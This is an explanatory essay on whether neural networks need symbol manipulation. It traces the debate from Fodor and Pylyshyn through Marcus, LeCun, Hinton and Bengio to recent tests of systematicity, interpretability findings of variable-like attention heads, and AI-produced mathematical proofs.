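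One deficiency was how much experience networks needed. Those that learned from labelled examples needed too many labels, and those that learned by trial and error from rewards needed far too many trials, while people learn to drive with a few hours of practice. Another was that the best systems tended to do worse when they moved from the laboratory to the field. Theorists usually assume that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases, but that assumption fails when the world changes. Finally, deep learning did best at tasks that feel effortless, such as recognizing an object, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls system 1 tasks. Its use for system 2 tasks, which take a deliberate sequence of steps, was "still in its infancy."

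These concessions come close to the symbolists' complaints of 1988. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio note in the article that people correctly interpret new combinations of familiar concepts, even very improbable ones, as long as the combinations follow patterns of grammar and meaning they already know. People can imagine driving a vehicle on the moon, for instance. This ability is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity, and the article raises the question of how to build networks that have it.

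"Deep Learning for AI" offers research directions rather than results. One is to let groups of neurons stand for whole objects and their properties. Another is to add "fast weights", which change quickly and soon fade, to the ordinary weights that training changes slowly. Fast weights would give a network a short-term memory. It could then interrupt a task, use the same neurons for a smaller task of the same kind, and resume the first task. This would provide a form of recursion, the ability to apply a procedure within itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn used recursion to explain how people understand clauses inside clauses.

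### The symbolists' goals by other means

Near its end, the article lists the goals of symbolic AI: reasoning, dividing knowledge into pieces that can easily be recombined in a series of steps, and manipulating "abstract variables, types, and instances." A variable is a placeholder, like x in a formula. A type is a category such as "dog", and an instance is one particular dog. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wanted networks that could do all of this while still computing with vectors. Their reasons for keeping vectors were that networks can learn efficiently from large amounts of data, connect abstract concepts to perception and action, handle uncertainty, and use distributed representations.

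The three ended their 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning by calling for new paradigms to replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors." In the 2021 article they still reject hand-written rules, but they now credit the symbolists with having identified the right abilities.

Whether vectors are really a different means depends on how such a network would work internally. If it used variables that could take any value and rules that responded only to structure, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say it implemented a symbol system. If similarities between vectors still influenced each step, as with Tuesday and Thursday, it would be a different kind of system. The 2021 article does not settle this, because nobody had yet built the network it describes.

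### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued alongside Steven Pinker that minds need symbols, wanted hybrid systems, which join a trained network to symbolic machinery that is usually built by hand. His *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022) restates a case he first made at length in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The book showed that three-layer networks failed to learn several aspects of symbol manipulation, and Marcus concluded that other networks were not guaranteed to learn them either.

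The problem centres on variables. Suppose a network has to copy four binary digits from its input to its output, and every training example ends in 0. The last input unit is then always off. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the output of the unit it leads from, so the weights from this unit never change, while the last output unit learns to stay off. Given 1111, the network will probably answer 1110. A program with the rule "for any x, output x" gives 1111, because the rule applies to every value of x, including values absent from the examples.

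A network that used the same weights for all four positions would not fail in this way, since what it learned about the first digit would also apply to the last. LeCun's convolutional networks share weights like this across every place in an image. Marcus cites them as evidence for his side, because the sharing is a built-in constraint that makes learning far more efficient, and he thinks built-in symbol manipulation might help even more. They are evidence that built-in structure helps, but their structure isn't symbolic, so they don't settle whether networks need symbols.

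Marcus also cites experiments in his laboratory in which infants, long before any formal education, generalized abstract patterns beyond the examples they had heard. He therefore thinks that either symbol manipulation is innate or something else innate makes it possible to acquire. In 2012 he warned that deep learning would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to", and in 2022 he pointed out that Minerva, then a new language model, still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

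### Hurdle or wall?

His 2022 essay replied to *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, which the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun had published in *Noema* earlier that year. Browning and LeCun agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but denied that anyone has to build the ability in. In their view, people invented symbols to coordinate with one another, and each person learns to use them through general learning abilities. They thought a network could learn to use symbols too, by completing patterns in examples of their use.

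They admitted that the networks of 2022 did this unreliably. The image generator DALL-E did very well when asked for a Roman sculpture of a bearded, bespectacled philosopher in a tropical shirt. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. It could attach several properties to one object but often mixed them up when there were two objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn had described the same confusion using sentences about Bill and Sally. Browning and LeCun called the problem a hurdle and noted that people who had predicted the failure of deep learning had been wrong before. Marcus replied that past success is weak evidence about a different problem.

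Browning and LeCun also had a technical objection to hybrids. Backpropagation works because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. If a symbolic module jumps from one discrete answer to another, error signals cannot pass through it to the network below. Marcus answered that symbols need not rule out backpropagation, and that researchers were exploring many ways to combine the two.

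The quarrel was partly about the word "hybrid". Browning and LeCun used it for a system with a built-in symbolic module. Marcus also used it for a network that has learned to manipulate symbols, because he separated how a system works from how it came to work that way. He read their essay as a major concession, noting that LeCun had dismissed his defence of symbols as "mostly wrong" in 2018. He was right that LeCun's tone had changed. On the substantive question, Marcus said that nobody he knew of had denied that symbol manipulation might be learnable, but he thought it unlikely and saw no reliable sign of it in the networks of the time. Better networks could resolve this disagreement.

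### Bengio: networks designed for deliberate reasoning

Bengio has emphasized system 2, or deliberate reasoning, more than the other two have. In a December 2019 debate with Marcus, he explicitly denied that AI needs symbol manipulation, and by 2022 he had spent several years trying to get deep learning to reason deliberately. Marcus thought this work looked "suspiciously like" an attempt to implement what had made people want symbols.

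The 2021 article cites several of Bengio's own papers in its discussion of higher-level cognition. One proposes recurrent independent mechanisms, a design that divides a network into modules it can recombine for new situations. Others explore how networks might learn cause and effect by being trained to keep working after an intervention changes part of a system. The article also suggests building in assumptions from neuroscience about how conscious reasoning works. Bengio in these years thought the missing part was a trained network with a different structure, one suited to reasoning. Marcus's remark has some force here, since modules that recombine do some of what symbols do. But the network would still have to learn what its modules represent, whereas a symbolic programmer would specify this by hand.

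### LeCun: world models instead of word prediction

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is now executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. In their published conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss what LeCun thinks language models lack. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks this requires a few conceptual breakthroughs rather than scaling up.

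A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, which contains many details that the earlier frames do not determine. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network, the encoder, converts what it observes into a vector, and another part predicts the vector of what comes next. Training compares the predicted vector with the encoder's vector for what actually came next. Because the network does not have to reproduce the picture, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But an encoder that gave the same vector for every input would also make prediction perfect, and its vectors would be useless, so training must also make it keep as much information as it can.

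LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of every molecule. He wants to use such predictions in a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A machine with a world model could plan by searching for a series of actions that leads to a goal, even in new situations. LeCun says pure language models don't search this way. Some newer systems generate many sequences of words and use a second network to choose the best, which he considers a very primitive form of this search. He thinks machines should search among abstract vectors, as he believes people do.

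He also argues that developers can never train a language model on every question, so there will always be unusual ones on which an apparently brilliant system "suddenly looks totally stupid."

These arguments are most persuasive for robots and other machines that have to act in the physical world, and least persuasive for mathematics and programming. LeCun himself says the argument about video does not apply to text, where he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked. He also notes that a computer can run programs and check mathematical proofs, which lets a system rate its own attempts without human help. He thinks the missing parts are a different trained network and a search procedure. Search comes from symbolic AI, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver around it in the 1950s, but LeCun's version would search among vectors instead of symbols.

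### Hinton: understanding through prediction

Hinton thinks that language models already understand what they say, in much the way people do. Critics call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string likely words together without understanding. Hinton told Mounk that this describes a cruder method, which uses a table of common phrases to guess that "chips" follows "fish and". He argued that predicting the first word of an answer very well requires understanding the question, so training a network to predict well forces it to understand.

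The argument depends on how well the network actually predicts. A poor predictor may rely on shallow regularities, and only tests can show how far a given model has gone beyond them. The argument also allows for symbols, since a network might become good at prediction by learning to use them internally. Hinton has a different account of what happens inside the network. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his January 2026 lecture in Hobart, Australia, he compares words to flexible Lego blocks with thousands of dimensions, which change shape until they fit together. Someone who hears "She scrummed him with the frying pan" can guess at once what "scrummed" means, because the other words limit its possible meanings.

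In the same lecture Hinton attacked Noam Chomsky, the linguist who holds that people are born with knowledge of grammar. He had already called the idea that language isn't learned "obviously absurd" in a talk in Sweden, which Anatol Wegner discusses in *Hinton vs Chomsky* (2024). Chomsky had objected that language models cannot explain why certain constructions occur in no human language. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of Hinton's lecture at Queen's University in Canada on 29 January 2026, he replied that this is like saying nobody understands cars unless they can explain why none have five wheels, and that what matters about a car is why pressing the accelerator makes it go faster.

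He also mentioned a test that Chomsky thought language models would fail. In "John is easy to please", John is the one being pleased, while in "John is eager to please" he does the pleasing. The sentences differ by one word but have different structures, and chatbots tell them apart. That is good evidence that networks can learn grammatical structure without built-in grammar, but weaker evidence about children, because large language models learn from trillions of examples, whereas a person lives for only about two billion seconds, as Hinton himself told Mounk. Chomsky's question about missing constructions also remains fair for a theory of human language, as does Pinker and Prince's complaint that the past-tense model could learn rules found in no language.

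Hinton expects systems to get better at reasoning through more training, much of it on material they produce themselves. His example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. One network suggests moves and another judges positions. The program then explores what would follow from a move, and if the move keeps leading to defeat, training changes the network that suggested it, so slow reasoning improves fast intuition. Hinton thinks a language model could do something similar by looking for contradictions among its own beliefs and correcting them. He also thinks mathematics suits the method, because a system can make a conjecture and then try to prove it.

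Of the three, Hinton comes closest to saying that networks need only more training. He accepts that the brain may learn in a way that needs less data, but considers self-generated data the more promising route for AI. Marcus could still credit part of AlphaZero to the hybrid approach, since people wrote the procedure that explores the moves. Hinton's plan for language models would weaken that argument if the trained network learned to explore on its own.

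## Evidence from trained networks: behaviour, inner workings and mathematical proofs

Researchers can now test questions that connectionists and symbolists once only argued about, but the two sides disagree about what the results would prove. They dispute whether behaving systematically is enough for a network to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, or whether its design must also guarantee that it will. They also disagree about who is right if training produces something like symbols inside a network, and about whether a network is a hybrid system if it uses a proof checker, a symbolic program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

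### Learning invented words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a standard transformer. They added no symbolic machinery. Instead they trained the network on a long series of small language-learning problems, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each problem has its own made-up language, in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on them. A simple one might look like this:

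| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | blue |
| kiki | green |
| dax blicket | red red red |
| fep blicket | blue blue blue |
| kiki blicket | ? |

Anyone who works out that "kiki" means "green" and "blicket" means "three times" will answer "green green green", although "kiki" has so far appeared only on its own. The network receives the whole list as a single input, and training corrects its answer to the last line. The words have new meanings in the next problem, so memorizing that "kiki" is green doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to extract meanings from examples and combine them. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a new language.

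Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same test, with 14 examples and ten questions. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time and the network 82.4 percent. On questions that needed longer answers than any of the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent. Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed typically human mistakes into the network's training, in about the proportions they had observed in people, so it is less impressive that the network also made some of these mistakes, such as giving one circle for every word.

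In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested a version of the network trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the structure of the examples, generated 100 new questions and asked each one with every possible pairing of words and colours. Changing the pairing should not affect the network's accuracy. The network was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could answer one question in which the same new colour word appeared three times, but often failed when a familiar colour word replaced the first of the three. Its accuracy on the altered question was 62 percent when the new colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow.

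The network also depended heavily on the output lengths it had seen in training, where every operation had produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once", which leaves the circle as it is. It failed on these lengths even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any operations that produced four circles, those networks could not reliably handle that length, although they had seen shorter and longer outputs.

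Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that, if one ignores the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 languages in Lake and Baroni's validation set used a combination of operations that had already occurred in the 100,000 training problems. The network may therefore have recognized many combinations instead of working them out. It got only 41 percent of answers right on its worst problem, partly because it confused "twice" with "thrice".

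These results are strong evidence that this network is not systematic, but weaker evidence about networks in general, because this one is a small, special-purpose model that handles only a handful of invented words and colours. No one gave the new questions to people, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. They cite a score for only one large model, GPT-4, which got 58 percent on the original task in 2023. Language models have improved greatly since then.

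### Does behaviour settle the question?

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score would not have been enough. They imagine minds that can think exactly four thoughts: a loves a, a loves b, b loves a, and b loves b. A mind that stored these as a list would behave systematically, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four thoughts and never just three. Breaking the thoughts down into a, b and "loves" does explain this. Fodor and McLaughlin had demanded the same kind of explanation from Smolensky.

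In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that people's behaviour no longer shows that human thinking works by manipulating symbols. They point out that some of the strongest evidence for symbols in the human mind was that people combine ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from a few examples. Networks now do these things too. About 67 percent of the sentences that the early language model GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that occurred nowhere in its training data, and later models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

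Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role, using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. A system can be described by the problem it solves and the ideal solution to that problem, or by the steps it takes to reach an answer. They think that logic and grammar belong in the first kind of description, and that brains and artificial networks approximate them by other means. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the second kind, the steps themselves.

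This argument exposes a weakness in the demand for a guarantee. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from what people can do that the brain's design guarantees systematic thought, without looking inside the brain to find that design. If behaviour is poor evidence about networks, it is also poor evidence about people. But the argument works only to the extent that networks behave like people, and the retest weakened one of its examples. Griffiths and colleagues also concede that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and that people learn a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, a tiny fraction of what the models need.

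### Variables inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbols directly. They studied Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights that anyone can download and inspect. Its task was to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB, which Marcus and his colleagues had used to test seven-month-old infants. For example:

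- lamp frog lamp
- door salt door
- king milk …

The answer is "king". If the first two lines had been "lamp frog frog" and "door salt salt", it would be "milk". The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model got 95 percent right.

Three groups of attention heads perform most of the computation. A head is one of many modules in a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values.

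1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each complete line with the words before it. Most heads pass on information about the word they find. These mainly pass on its position. The second "lamp" matches the first word of its line, so it gets a vector that marks it as an A, and so does the second "door".
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks from the complete lines to predict that the missing item is also an A.
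3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills the A position in the unfinished line, which is "king".

Yang and colleagues compare the last step to a computer program looking up the value of a variable. Any word can fill the A position, and Marcus doubted that networks would acquire this ability by training.

Activity that looks like a variable might have no effect on the answer, so Yang and colleagues also intervened in the model. They compared lines such as "lamp frog lamp" and "frog lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but "lamp" is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied the activity of the abstraction heads at this last word from the ABB run into the ABA run. The model's preference shifted from "king" towards "milk", which would not have happened if the heads carried only the identity of the word. In another test, they switched off the heads they had identified,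 a few at a time, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

Yang and colleagues think the findings support the symbolists' claim that human-like reasoning needs symbols of some kind, whether innate or learned, but count against their claim that networks need built-in symbolic machinery. On this reading, the connectionists were right that networks could learn symbols without it. Taylor Webb co-wrote both this paper and the article by Griffiths and colleagues, so the two interpretations don't come from rival camps.

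The case for the symbolists is weaker than the case against built-in machinery. Switching off the heads shows that Llama relies on them, but not that every network would need them. The marks also keep some information about the particular word, whereas in a strict symbol system the word would make no difference to the rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that something similar may be true of people, since they too reason better about some subjects than others.

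### Why such mechanisms develop

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. They tested whether a network used an abstract mark by subtracting the average activity for ABA from its activity at the last word of the example and adding the average for ABB. They counted how often this changed the network's answer to the one that ABB requires, and repeated the test in the other direction.

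The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data. It was close to zero with 200 training examples and 100 percent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5 percent for networks that learned two patterns and 95 percent for networks that learned ten. The networks with small vocabularies and few patterns could solve the task using statistics about individual words, and developed abstract marks only after much longer training. Networks could therefore get right answers without symbols, at least on familiar kinds of example.

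One version of the experiment resembles Marcus's copying task, in which the last digit is always 0 during training. In training, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B, and the test swapped these roles. Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, but those with much larger vocabularies passed.

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer one at a time, then tried a plain network with four hidden layers and no attention. It reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. Some of the failures Marcus found in simple networks may therefore have come from narrow training data rather than from the networks themselves.

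Chalmers said that connectionists needed to explain how development reliably leads to a systematic mind. Li and Webb provide a small part of that explanation for a toy task, where varied examples make shortcuts useless, so training produces the general solution. However, their networks developed only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the pattern to new words by a different method. It is not yet known how the network without attention applies the pattern.

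### Two proofs

Mathematical research takes a great deal of reasoning, far more than completing "king milk", and in the autumn of 2026 trained networks solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how waves focus. It holds that waves can become extremely concentrated only briefly, so that at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at the worst one. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension from one of its models on 18 October 2026. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation. A version in Lean, a widely used proof checker, was ready the next day.

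The other problem, VP versus VNP, is about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains it with two similar formulas. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas combine one product for every way of choosing one number from each row without using a column twice. A ten-by-ten table has 3,628,800 such products, but the determinant has a shortcut that avoids calculating them all. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the work needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

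Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture about four hours apart in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude found its proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and cites Cambridge researcher Tom Gur's view that the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

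A proof is a demanding test of step-by-step reasoning because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. If a system got each step right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrected itself, a proof of 1,000 steps would be sound only about 37 percent of the time. A network that produces long proofs must either make very few errors or find and repair them. In 2021 Hinton, LeCun and Bengio listed deliberate reasoning among deep learning's main weaknesses. These proofs show that trained networks can now reason deliberately at the level of research, and that they can contribute new ideas as well as follow familiar steps.

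Trained networks do not always succeed. OpenAI released a large batch of results on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the batch four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, of which it had completely solved 63 percent. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 more had needed repairs.

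### What symbolic tools and data contributed

The model had the argument for the local smoothing proof a day before the Lean version existed, so Lean did not find the proof. The order was the same for an earlier group of results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. In May 2026 another model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says this was a general-purpose model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. According to a note on the Lean community's forum, the model OpenAI tried on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems used no code, Lean or other tools.

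A network working with Lean is a hybrid system in the usual sense, but in these cases the network found the argument and Lean checked it. A mathematician who checks a proof with Lean has still done the thinking. The proofs are therefore poor evidence that reasoning requires a built-in symbolic module, although Lean makes the results much easier to trust.

Symbolic machinery may have contributed more during training. Griffiths and colleagues note that developers train language models on large amounts of computer code and use symbolic verifiers to improve their reasoning. If a verifier only accepts or rejects an answer, its output changes abruptly, which Browning and LeCun thought would block backpropagation. Training by trial and error avoids this problem by treating the verifier's output as a reward and changing the weights to make reasoning that succeeds more likely, so no error signal has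 to pass through the verifier. The verifier can then influence how the network reasons without being present when the network is used.

Marcus could reasonably count this as a contribution from the symbolic side. A connectionist could reply that schools also teach people with formulas and marked exercises, and nobody infers from this that pupils have a built-in proof checker. Griffiths and colleagues accept the comparison only in part, because children learn from far less code than language models do. They leave open whether a network could acquire these abilities without so much symbolic material.

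### Easy questions

Models that can do research mathematics still make mistakes on questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

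Occasional slips would produce much of this drop. Four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time will all be right only about 89 percent of the time. Each of the five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so no family was completely beyond them. They could answer a question and then miss a close variant of it, which is a mild form of the patchy ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no mind has. Symbolists usually explain people's lapses by saying that people have an ability but sometimes fail to use it. That explanation fits these models fairly well, but not Lake and Baroni's network, which never answered even a quarter of the new questions correctly.

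Among all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This partly reverses the pattern of 2021, when recognizing objects was still deep learning's great strength. LeCun's complaint that language models lack a good grasp of the physical world fits the remaining errors better than Marcus's complaint that networks lack symbols. But the errors don't rule out Marcus's explanation, because counting the mugs without steam also requires the model to track which property belongs to which object.
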